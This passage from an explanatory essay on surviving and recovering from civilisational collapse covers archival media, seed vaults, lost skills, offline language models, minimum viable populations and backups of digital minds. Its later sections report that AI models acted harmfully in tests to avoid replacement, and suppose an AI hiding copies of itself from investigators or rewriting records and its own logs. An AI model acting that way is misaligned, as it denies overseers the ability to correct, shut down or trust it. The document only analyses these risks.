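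The 5,000-year estimate also holds only if nothing destroys both copies together. If a shared cause, such as a flood or a faulty software update, did so once a century on average, the expected time would fall to 98 years. As with generators, faster repair would then hardly help, and neither would a third copy unless it escaped the shared cause.

A collapse could stop repairs altogether. Two ordinary disks holding the same data, each lasting ten years on average, would then preserve it for only about 15 years. An archive meant to survive without maintenance needs a medium with a very long average lifetime.

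### Film, glass, ceramic and nickel

Several companies offer such media. The lifetimes in the table are their makers' claims.

| Medium | Example | Claimed lifetime | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic film | Arctic World Archive, GitHub's code archive | 500 to 1,000 years or more | A lens and light for text; a scanner and computer for data |
| Glass written by laser | Microsoft's Project Silica | More than 10,000 years | A special microscope, a computer and decoding software |
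| Ceramic layer on glass | Cerabyte | More than 5,000 years | A microscope camera and a computer |
| Etched nickel discs | Arch Mission Foundation's lunar library | Thousands of years or far longer | A microscope for the pages; a computer for any digital layers |

The Norwegian company Piql opened the Arctic World Archive in a disused Svalbard coal mine in 2017. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, deposited 186 reels of film there in 2020. The reels hold 21 terabytes of public software, mostly as patterns of tiny dots, with a human-readable guide to decoding them. But the archive is near the Seed Vault, so an attack on Svalbard, or the loss of its only large airport, could put both out of reach.

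Glass can hold more data in less space. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that they could store 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. They extrapolated the claimed lifetime from ageing tests at high temperature. This method, which the seed equations also use, can miss slow kinds of damage. In 2025 Cerabyte publicised a test that looked harsher, in which a sample survived boiling in salt water and baking in an oven. The result is encouraging evidence that the material could survive a fire or flood, but it is little help in judging whether it would last 5,000 years.

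A durable archive can be too far away to be useful. The lunar library, a stack of nickel discs holding some 30 million pages, was aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet when it crashed on the Moon in 2019. The discs may have survived, but people recovering from a collapse would need to rebuild a space programme to reach them.

Stored data also needs a format that people can still read later. In 1986 the BBC recorded a portrait of British life on laserdiscs, and within about 15 years hardly any working players remained. The Domesday Book, the 1086 survey of England that inspired the project, was still legible.

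Seed vaults also need records of what they hold. *Document or Lose It* lists the information a genebank needs about each sample, including its germination rate, its quantity and where its duplicates are. Without this information, a breeder would have to grow thousands of packets to find drought-resistant barley. NordGen has therefore been attaching a strip of film to each box in Svalbard, with the box's data printed on it. By the end of 2025, every box deposited up to 2023 had a strip, so the collection no longer depends entirely on an online database.

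### Why a record is not a skill

Readers may understand every word of a manual and still fail to do what it describes. Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

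Even the original experts may not know which details of a process matter. In 1989, American factories stopped making Fogbank, a secret warhead material. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had records of the process but few of the people who had carried it out, and the new batches were faulty. Investigators eventually found that an impurity in one of the old ingredients had been essential, and that modern purification removed it. The original workers had never known it mattered.

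Skills disappear when people stop using them, even without a catastrophe, and a stored book about building kayaks would not replace a community that still builds them. Turchin and Green suggest that far northern peoples could survive an ice age, but would be less likely to survive a collapse if they had come to depend on rifles and motor boats and lost their older techniques.

Missing tools create a similar problem. A recipe for an antibiotic may assume clean glassware, pure chemicals and a reliable refrigerator, each of which needs its own instructions. Languages can also be lost. Scholars can assign probable sounds to many signs of Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but no one understands the language. Egyptian hieroglyphs were unreadable for about 1,400 years, until scholars deciphered them using the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in hieroglyphs and Greek. An archive for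 distant readers should therefore include pictures and the same text in several languages.

### Restart manuals and offline language models

Restart manuals are meant to supply the missing steps. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) explains the basics of farming, chemistry, medicine and power for people starting again after a collapse. The Long Now Foundation in San Francisco has collected a few thousand books for the same purpose. These collections can save readers centuries of trial and error by teaching them, for example, that germs cause disease. But nobody has tested how much a group could make with such a manual and no expert help, so its value for rebuilding industry is unproven.

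The text and pictures of the English Wikipedia fit on a cheap memory card, and anyone can download a language model that runs on a laptop without the internet. Such a model can answer questions in plain words, translate, and adapt instructions to the materials at hand. A nurse could describe a patient's symptoms to it instead of searching an index.

It can also invent an answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b, an August 2025 model that runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, on short factual questions without web access. It answered about 7% correctly and 91% wrongly, and declined the rest. A larger model in the same family, which needs far more expensive hardware, got about 17% right and 78% wrong. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates overstate the errors on everyday questions, and newer models may do better. But they show that a small model will usually produce an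 answer even when it lacks the information, and a confident wrong answer about a drug dose or the wiring of a generator could kill someone.

Survivors could reduce this danger by using the model to find pages in a stored library, then reading those pages for themselves. Asking a second model would be a weaker check, since models often make the same mistakes. The computer would need power and would probably wear out within about ten years, so a community should print the instructions it cannot do without and use the model to train people while the computer still works.

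### What vaults could do in the AI era

An engineered pandemic would leave most libraries and genebanks intact, so a distant vault would add little unless society collapsed. A vault would matter much more if someone released a disease of wheat or rice, because breeders would need to search old varieties for resistance, and some of those varieties may exist only in a few collections.

After an attack on infrastructure, engineers need network diagrams, backup configuration files and clean copies of control software within hours. Paper and disconnected disks in the control room would serve them better than film stored in the Arctic. These copies need regular updates, because a repair crew using a decade-old diagram may go to a substation that no longer exists.

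The evidence from Aleppo applies best to a great war, though the war in Syria was much smaller. Seeds in Svalbard could help farmers replant lost varieties after a nuclear winter if someone could fetch them. They could not feed people during the winter, and Svalbard might not escape the fighting because Norway belongs to NATO.

Vaults for seeds, data and knowledge would not help if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, because nobody would be left to open them. If the AI left survivors but aimed to keep them weak, it could destroy the vaults, since their locations are public.

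During a gradual loss of control, archives could preserve instructions for work that machines had taken over, but these would help people take the work back only if some people kept practising it. People would also need records they could trust, because an AI system that manages a country's documents could delete or rewrite laws, land titles or its own logs, whether on someone's orders or for its own purposes.

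Automatic copying offers little protection against forgery. Backup software that treats the newest version as correct will replace every good copy with the forged one. If only two copies exist and they differ, an archivist cannot tell from the copies alone which is genuine. Film and glass are safer because nobody can rewrite them over a network, though a thief or a soldier could still destroy them.

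Archivists can detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering even one letter gives a different code, and with a good method nobody can feasibly forge a file with the original code. An archive could print the codes in newspapers in several countries, so that a forger would have to change all the printed copies too. A matching code shows that a file hasn't changed since the code was calculated, but not that its contents were accurate. In 2023 NordGen reviewed its own seed deposits in Svalbard and found that the database listed 12 samples that had never been in the boxes, an error that checking the database's hash would not have revealed.

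## What survivors need in order to recover

An archive is useful only if enough people survive to read it and raise children who can carry on the work. The minimum viable population is the smallest group with an acceptable chance of lasting for many generations. Published estimates for humans range from 98 to 44,000, mainly because researchers made different assumptions about births, disasters and what counts as success.

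### Inbreeding and random loss

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do no damage unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. Relatives often share such variants, so their children are at greater risk. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both descend from one copy in a shared ancestor. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) lists F as 25% for the children of a brother and sister and 6.25% for those of first cousins, and takes 5% as the level at which harm begins.

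In a small, isolated group, everyone eventually becomes related. If N adults pair up at random, the inbreeding coefficient, F, rises by about 1/(2N) each generation. With 50 parents, it rises by about one percentage point a generation and passes 5% in the sixth. With 500 parents, reaching 5% takes about 50 generations. Population growth slows the rise because each generation has more parents than the last. If the group of 50 grows by a third every generation, F levels off at about 4%.

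Small groups also lose useful gene variants by chance. If a variant that protects against some disease makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in the old population, there is a 37% chance that none of 50 founders has it, but almost no chance that all of 500 lack it. Chance can also skew the sex ratio of a small group. In a band with only four children, the chance that all are of one sex is 1 in 8.

### Why estimates range from 98 to 44,000

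As a reference point for his analysis, Hanson assumed that humanity needs 100 survivors living fairly close together. Matheny took this figure from Hanson, so his use of it is not independent evidence. Hanson cited genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the New World. Such studies infer the size of a founding group from its living descendants, so they cannot detect groups that died out. They show that 70 founders can succeed, but not how often. Hanson also warned that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered and could not come together.

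The most detailed simulations come from researchers planning starships on which many generations would live. According to *HERITAGE* (2017), the anthropologist John Moore calculated that a 200-year voyage without newcomers should start with 150 to 180 people. In Marin and Beluffi's simulations of a 6,300-year voyage, when women were limited to an average of two children, a crew of 150 died out after about 630 years and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300. The larger crew lasted only about twice as long because two children per woman could not make up for members who were infertile or died young.

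Marin and Beluffi then let the limit vary. Women had three children on average while the ship was less than 90% full, and couples stopped conceiving at 90%. With this rule and limits on inbreeding, 98 people were enough for every simulated voyage to succeed, even though a disaster killed 30% of the crew in year 2500. But the founders were all unrelated. When Marin and Beluffi banned inbreeding completely, a crew of 25 couples died out about half the time.

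Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) set a higher standard, requiring the travellers to stay in good health for five generations despite inbreeding, lost diversity and at least one severe catastrophe. He concluded that a few hundred people would be far too few and recommended 40,000. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him saying that 10,000 could survive "even a bad disease sweep".

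| Estimate by | People | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Managed births, unrelated founders, one disaster |
| Hanson | 100 | Survivors close together in a healthy environment |
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years without newcomers |
| A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog | About 4,500 | 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years with modern Sri Lankan birth and death rates |
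| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Good health for five generations despite a severe catastrophe |

Survivors on Earth would have an advantage over a starship's crew, because they could spread over empty land and multiply. However, nobody would have screened them for health or kinship, and they might be hungry. A few hundred people could plausibly be enough for recovery if their numbers grew quickly, but several thousand would be much safer.

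Luisa Rodriguez, who studied survival after a collapse for the Forethought Foundation, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people for the minimum group size. She points out that a smaller group would not necessarily die out. The world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, yet their population grew by about 1.5% a year on average.

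### From a thousand people to a million

If a population of N₀ people grows at a rate g each year, it reaches N after

t = ln(N/N₀) / ln(1 + g)

A population of 1,000 growing at 1% a year reaches a million after about 694 years. At 2%, it takes about 350 years. Hanson estimates that the world's farming population doubled only about once every thousand years before industry, and at that rate the same increase would take about 10,000 years.

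With 28 years between generations, a population grows 1% a year only if women raise an average of about 2.6 children to adulthood. If half of all children died young, each woman would have to bear more than five. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two, and survivors might continue to have so few even after losing modern medicine. Disasters would also slow growth. A famine that killed 30% of the population would undo 36 years of growth at 1%, so one such famine every 36 years would keep the population from growing.

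### Leftover food, farms and factories

Survivors would first live on supplies left over from the old society, during what Rodriguez calls the grace period. She roughly estimates that these supplies would last billions of people between several months and a year. A much smaller population could live on them for a decade or more, until the food spoiled. She expects violent competition until the number of survivors matches the available food.

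Survivors would have to learn to produce their own food before supplies ran out. This can be very hard. Members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they did not know how the Inuit hunted. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already have many of the necessary skills. Others could learn while they still had knives, matches and plastic sheeting. She cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million people through hunting and gathering with very simple tools, and perhaps three billion through skilled traditional farming.

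Industry needs farmers who produce a surplus. In a separate post, Rodriguez summarizes a path to industry based on Lewis Dartnell's restart manual. With good seed, manure, crop rotation and horse-drawn tools, one farm worker could feed five other people. Those five could fire bricks, work metal and make lime for mortar and for improving soil. They could also heat wood in a closed vessel to produce charcoal, solvents and tar. Waterwheels and windmills could drive the first generators.

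### Foragers or machines

Hanson doubts that a tiny group could use much of what industry left behind. A hundred people cannot support industry and perhaps not even farming, so he expects them to retrace human history, from foraging to farming and, much later, industry. Machines would soon break down, and most books would describe work that nobody could do. He therefore suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. They could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live in a protected region where they practised their skills.

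He estimates that humanity could regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years of starting to grow as fast as early farmers did. Twenty doublings would turn 100 people into only about 105 million, so his estimate also seems to depend on faster growth once industry returned. He argues that it matters little on a cosmic scale whether recovery takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand, so long as somebody survives.

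Rodriguez expects the remains of industry to speed recovery considerably. Our ancestors needed two or three centuries of improvements to make a precise metal screw, but survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop and use it to cut more. They could melt down scrap instead of smelting ore. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries.

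People can lose a skill even when they still have books about it and examples of what it produced. Europeans walked past the Pantheon for centuries without knowing how to make Roman concrete. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Small groups are especially likely to lose skills, because most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

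Hanson and Rodriguez disagree partly because they imagine different numbers of survivors. Several hundred thousand people could include some doctors, machinists and chemists, and could immediately start using what was left of civilization. A group of 100 growing at 1% a year would need more than 900 years to reach a million. By then most books and buildings would be gone, though some iron and steel would remain. Hanson's foragers seem the better choice for a group that small.

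### Chances of extinction after a collapse

Rodriguez considered how likely different death tolls would be to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, cooling, perhaps a lasting pathogen | Fairly unlikely |
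| Between 8,000 and 80,000 | None | The chance passes 50% somewhere in this range |

Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups, it would be 45%.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation underestimates the risk if a shared cause, such as one long winter, could kill all the groups. Her categories are informed guesses based on only a few hours of work on most of these topics, and she calls her work a first step.

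### Fuel, climate and a second disaster

Miners have already taken the easiest coal, oil and ore. Hanson thinks this would matter little, since past growth rates do not seem to have depended much on natural resources. Rodriguez expects it to slow recovery without stopping it. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Such a mine would help only survivors who could reach it, but others could burn charcoal. Sulfur would be harder to get because most of the easily reached volcanic deposits are gone, so chemists would have to extract it from pyrite. Rodriguez is less confident that enough would remain after several collapses.

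Climate could be a bigger obstacle. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the last ice age, which suggests that farming depended more on a mild, stable climate than on rare ingenuity. If that is right, survivors would soon farm again in a similar climate. Rodriguez wrote her post on recovery between October 2019 and April 2020. By the time she published it more than two years later, she had become more pessimistic, mainly because she thought extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

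A slow recovery also leaves more time for a second disaster. Let M be the average number of years that recovery takes and h the yearly chance of extinction in the meantime. If both events happen at random, the chance that recovery comes first is

P = 1 / (1 + h · M)

Rodriguez's figures fit this formula. With a recovery time of 30,000 years and a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, P is about 97%. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a much more cautious upper limit based on the history of *Homo sapiens* alone, P falls to 32%. Neither risk estimate includes dangers caused by humans. If leftover weapons, war or a damaged climate raised the risk to 1 in 5,000 a year and recovery took 5,000 years, P would be 50%.

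### Whether industry depended on luck

Industry began only once, though farming began many times. If Mokyr is right that industrialization depended on particular European practices, a second industrial revolution is uncertain. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* discusses a similar argument by Jebari. Its reply, which it calls very speculative, is that British industry spread too fast for other societies to develop their own, so the single case does not prove that such revolutions are rare. Rodriguez adds that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China may have come close to industrializing, though historians disagree.

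She estimates that if history ran again, industry would follow farming after about 10,000 years on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then divides these times by 3 to 90 to account for the advantages survivors would have. This gives 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second.

The largest advantage in her calculation is that laws, institutions and a scientific outlook might survive, which she thinks could speed recovery five to ten times, though she admits this is very speculative. Without this advantage, her other factors would make recovery between half as fast and nine times as fast as the original path, so it would take about 1,100 to 18,000 years in the more optimistic case. Scientific habits may therefore be as useful to survivors as tools, though they are harder to store.

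### A simulation of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated 1,000 years of ten possible futures that Haqq-Misra and colleagues had described in 2025. In their model, a society uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays inactive for a fixed time, and starts again with part of its original stock. Seven of the ten societies collapsed in every run.

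In one scenario, a society with 600 units of resources uses 2.5 a year and collapses after 240 years. A century later it restarts with only 60 units, which last 24 years, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 years, it is active 38% of the time. If it recovered 80% of its original stock each time, later active periods would last 192 years and it would be active about 70% of the time. Across most scenarios, the recovered share and the rate of use affected the results more than the length of the delay before restarting or the risk of outside disasters.

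Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit their scenarios rather than deriving them from observations. Two of the three societies that usually lasted could not collapse, because they used up nothing and faced no disasters. The model guarantees recovery after every collapse, so it provides no evidence about how often a collapse would be permanent. The amount of technology that survives has almost no effect, because a society in the model needs only resources to be active. Blanco and colleagues argue that seed vaults and stores of knowledge would help, but their simulation did not test this.

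### What kind of society would return

Living standards could recover while other losses remained. GCRI argues that a catastrophe does permanent damage unless survivors recover enough to return to the path they would otherwise have followed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. A rebuilt society might have factories and hospitals but be a hereditary dictatorship, or it might be fairer than ours. No one can reliably estimate which is more likely. Preserving laws in an archive would not ensure that survivors obeyed them.

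Recovery can also bring back the danger that caused the collapse. People who rebuilt laboratories and computers after an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster would regain the means to cause another. An asteroid impact is different, because an advanced society would be better able to deflect the next one.

Let q be the chance that an industrial society collapses before it learns to control such dangers, and r the chance that it recovers. If every rebuilt society faces the same odds, the total chance of a permanent collapse is

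q(1 − r) / (1 − q · r)

If the chance of collapse (q) is 50% and the chance of recovery (r) is 90%, there is a 5% chance that a first collapse happens and is permanent. Including later collapses raises the total chance of permanent loss to about 9%. If survivors learned enough from the first collapse to cut q to 10% afterwards, the total would be about 5.5%. An account of what went wrong could therefore be one of the most useful things to leave them, provided that it did not also explain how to cause another collapse.

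## Backing up and restoring digital minds

Recovery after a collapse would be slow partly because every child has to learn everything from the beginning. A digital mind, one that runs on a computer, could avoid this. Its operator could copy it with all its skills, store the copy somewhere safe and start it if the original failed. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole brain emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying human brains into computers, lists backup copies among the possible benefits. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, but developers already back up AI systems routinely.

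### What a backup has to contain

A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training and then holds fixed. They contain what the model learned in training, but not its current conversation, its saved notes about a user or its operator's instructions. Restoring only the weights would recover a model with the same knowledge of chemistry, for example, but no record of its work with anyone.

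People learn partly by strengthening and weakening the connections between neurons, so most of an emulated brain's parameters would change as it learned. A backup would need to record the wiring, the current strength of every connection, and perhaps the voltages and chemical concentrations at the moment of saving. The voltages may matter least, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and these patients usually wake with their memories intact.

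*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simulation needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. At the same rate, a model of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on about 100 large hard disks. The microscope images used to build it would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly a million times as much, so an archive would probably keep only the model. If the model's designers had left out something that later proved essential, it could not be recovered from the backups.

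The archive also needs the software that runs the mind, and either the right hardware or a program that imitates it, because different chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. In a language model, the resulting tiny difference can change one word, which then changes the rest of the answer.

To save a mind, the operator pauses it or uses software that captures its state at a single instant, because a copy made while the mind is changing could mix incompatible old and new parts. The operator then stores copies at several sites and uses cryptographic hashes to check them for damage. To restart a copy, the operator loads it onto compatible hardware and compares its answers with ones recorded earlier. This test is necessary even when the hashes match, because an intact file is useless without the right version of the software.

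### What is lost between saves

A restored mind resumes from its last save and remembers nothing later. If saves are T hours apart and failures come at random, it loses T/2 hours of experience on average. Saving more often reduces the loss but uses up computing time. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young worked out the interval that wastes the least time overall:

T ≈ √(2sM)

Here s is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The largest brain simulation on graphics chips used 14,012 of them. If each of those chips failed at the same rate as Meta's, M would be about 3.6 hours. With saves that took one minute, the best interval would be 21 minutes, and a failure would erase about 10 minutes of the simulation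 on average. But saving all 2 petabytes in a minute would require writing 33 terabytes a second, so the operator would have to save only what had changed since the last save.

Young's rule counts only wasted computing time, but a person might care more about a lost conversation than about a short delay. The operator could also record everything the mind saw and heard after the last save, then replay it after a restart. This would recreate the lost experience exactly only if the software responded the same way each time, including making the same random choices. Otherwise the mind would live through those minutes again and might end up slightly different.

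### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's inner workings at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. An emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

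The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with more recent results from 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Largest or best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten worms | About half | Reproduces basic movements |
| Fruit fly | 166,691 | All of the brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Predicts some responses in feeding and grooming |
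| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Covers particular circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 120,000 neurons | About 1 million | 9 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples in patients | 86 billion neurons with estimated wiring |

The fly count comes from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which maps a male fly's connectome, or which of its neurons connect to which. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes this as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. The human sample covers 0.00007% of a brain.

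The record number of neurons mapped in one animal has grown from 302 in 1986 to 166,691 in 2026, doubling every 4.4 years on average. At that pace, a complete human map would arrive around 2109. Since 2020, when the record was 25,000, the pace has been twice as fast, which would move the date to the late 2060s. Both dates are rough because the record grows in jumps and better AI could speed up the work. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more complicated.

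Computers are closer to the necessary scale than microscopes are. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region contains and how strongly regions connect, then generated the individual connections at random. The connections never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. Their program can recompute connections from a random seed instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use by 78%. A real person's connections cannot be regenerated this way, because they depend on what that person has lived through.

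For the fly, researchers have an exact wiring map, or connectome, but few other measurements. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. One well-known fly model gives every neuron the same settings and scales all the connections by a single constant.

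In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which produced several behaviours. Eon published a technical description on its website but no scientific paper or code. *The digital sphinx* responds to the claim with a deliberately absurd experiment. Its researchers connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the virtual body of a fly, and trained additional networks between them until the fly walked. Realistic behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a brain model is faithful, because training the additional networks can produce that behaviour. One reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm, and another wanted the experiment repeated with random wiring.

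The same weakness would make a human emulation hard to check, because a living brain has no hash to compare with the copy's. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed criteria and tests. Zanichelli and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate emulations.

Present methods record neurons while an animal is alive but map their wiring only after it has died. A person could therefore be backed up only once, at death, and could make regular backups only after becoming digital. The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review that identifies measurement, more than computing power, as the main barrier to modeling one living person. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists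 will collect over five years. It also reported doubts about whether the plan is feasible and how useful the result would be.

### Promises to keep retired AI models

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists four downsides of retiring a model. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences. Finally, some models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4, for instance, strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option.

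A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist retirement, but the announcement includes no test of whether the promise to keep them changes behaviour. A model could also object to sitting unused on a disk.

Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one disk. Running it for the public costs much more, because each model needs its own computing capacity. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to others on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model, though it hopes to make past models public again one day.

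The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Some users were attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one of them asked for a clear policy on what happens to retired weights.

Anthropic's promise is a poor guarantee against catastrophe. It lasts only as long as the company, which a collapse could destroy, and it does not specify how many copies to keep or where. A reader of the same blog post suggested restarting old models from time to time. This would satisfy any wish the models had to go on running, and it would reveal missing software while people who could replace it were still around.

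### What copying adds to resilience

A digital mind needs no breathable air, clean water or farmland, and it could not catch a disease in a pandemic or starve in a nuclear winter. Its operator could also run it slowly to save power, or shut it down for a century, as long as the storage lasted and a person or machine could restart it.

A digital mind could also be sent as data. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would move a 2-petabyte mind across an ocean in about two days. Transmission to Mars would be much slower. In 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits a second from about Mars's average distance from Earth. At that speed, a 2-terabyte AI model would take a week to transmit and the 2-petabyte mind about 20 years, so a rocket carrying disks would deliver the mind much sooner.

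Above all, one surviving copy could start a new population. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as the supply of computers allows. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of emulated people that doubles about once a month. If the population grew at that rate, one mind would become a million after twenty doublings, in less than two years. Human survivors would need centuries to grow by the same factor.

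But Hanson's estimate assumes working factories, which a collapse might destroy. The supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used has 22,680 units, and their human-sized model needs at least 4,608, so it could hold four such brains. A group of 150, as in Jebari's refuge, would need 38 of these machines. The other human-sized simulation used 14,012 graphics chips. If each drew 300 watts, one brain would use 4.2 megawatts, nearly three times what lamps would need to grow food for 150 people underground. Feeding people therefore takes less power for now, though future hardware may be far more efficient and present AI models need much less.

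Digital minds would also depend on an industry that is very hard to rebuild. Survivors could farm with hand tools, but making computer chips takes specialised machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If 5% of a refuge's chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 60% would be left after ten years and 8% after fifty. Digital minds are therefore most promising against a pandemic that leaves power stations and factories intact, and least promising against a lasting failure of infrastructure.

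### The dangers of copied minds

Extra copies reduce the chance of losing a mind but give thieves more places to find it. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of a theft every year, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that somebody steals a copy. A thief could run a stolen person in secret, force the copy to work or torture it for passwords. Encryption helps, although losing the key would make every backup unreadable. The owners can split the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it.

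Someone could edit a digital mind before it is backed up. The backup would then preserve the change, and the restored person might have no way to notice it, so digital minds need the same protection against forgery as public records.

Identical copies are also prone to the same errors of judgement, another form of common-mode failure. A council of ten copies of one wise person might all miss the same error. Hanson expects most emulated people to be copies of a few hundred originals, whose tastes and blind spots would then shape a whole civilization. Copies diverge as they have different experiences, but a ruler who wanted obedience could prevent this by regularly replacing them with the saved version.

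Backing up digital minds could also keep a government unchanged for a very long time. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died in 1975, and many other dictatorships have loosened after the dictator's death. A digital dictator with good backups would not die of age or illness, and copies could fill the army and police with officers of proven loyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer by storing them in many places and correcting any drift. Copies of a dictator might still fight over who is in charge. If they didn't, people could permanently lose control of their society, even if it survived every disaster.

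Backups protect a dangerous AI just as well as a harmless one. Suppose an AI has hidden ten copies of itself and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each. They will miss at least one 65% of the time, and one is enough for the AI to spread again. Weights that a developer keeps offline are less worrying because they do nothing until somebody runs them. Researchers may also need them to learn what went wrong, but somebody could steal them. Anthropic's promise to keep its released models makes no exception for one that later proves dangerous. A safer rule would allow the company either to delete such a model or to keep it only in encrypted form, with the key split among outsiders.

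### Whether a restored copy is the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers entering the machine and believes the journey worked. A newer machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on. This replica is just like the first, although it is natural to think that this traveller is about to die. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character that continue one's own, whether or not that person is oneself. On that view, the dying traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

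It is harder to say whether a restored mind is the original person if an operator starts two copies of one backup. The copies are two people, so they can't both be the original, and neither has a better claim than the other. Some philosophers conclude that neither copy is the original, and that a single copy wouldn't be either. Parfit would reply that once we know how each copy is connected to the original, there is no further fact to discover about whether it is the same person.

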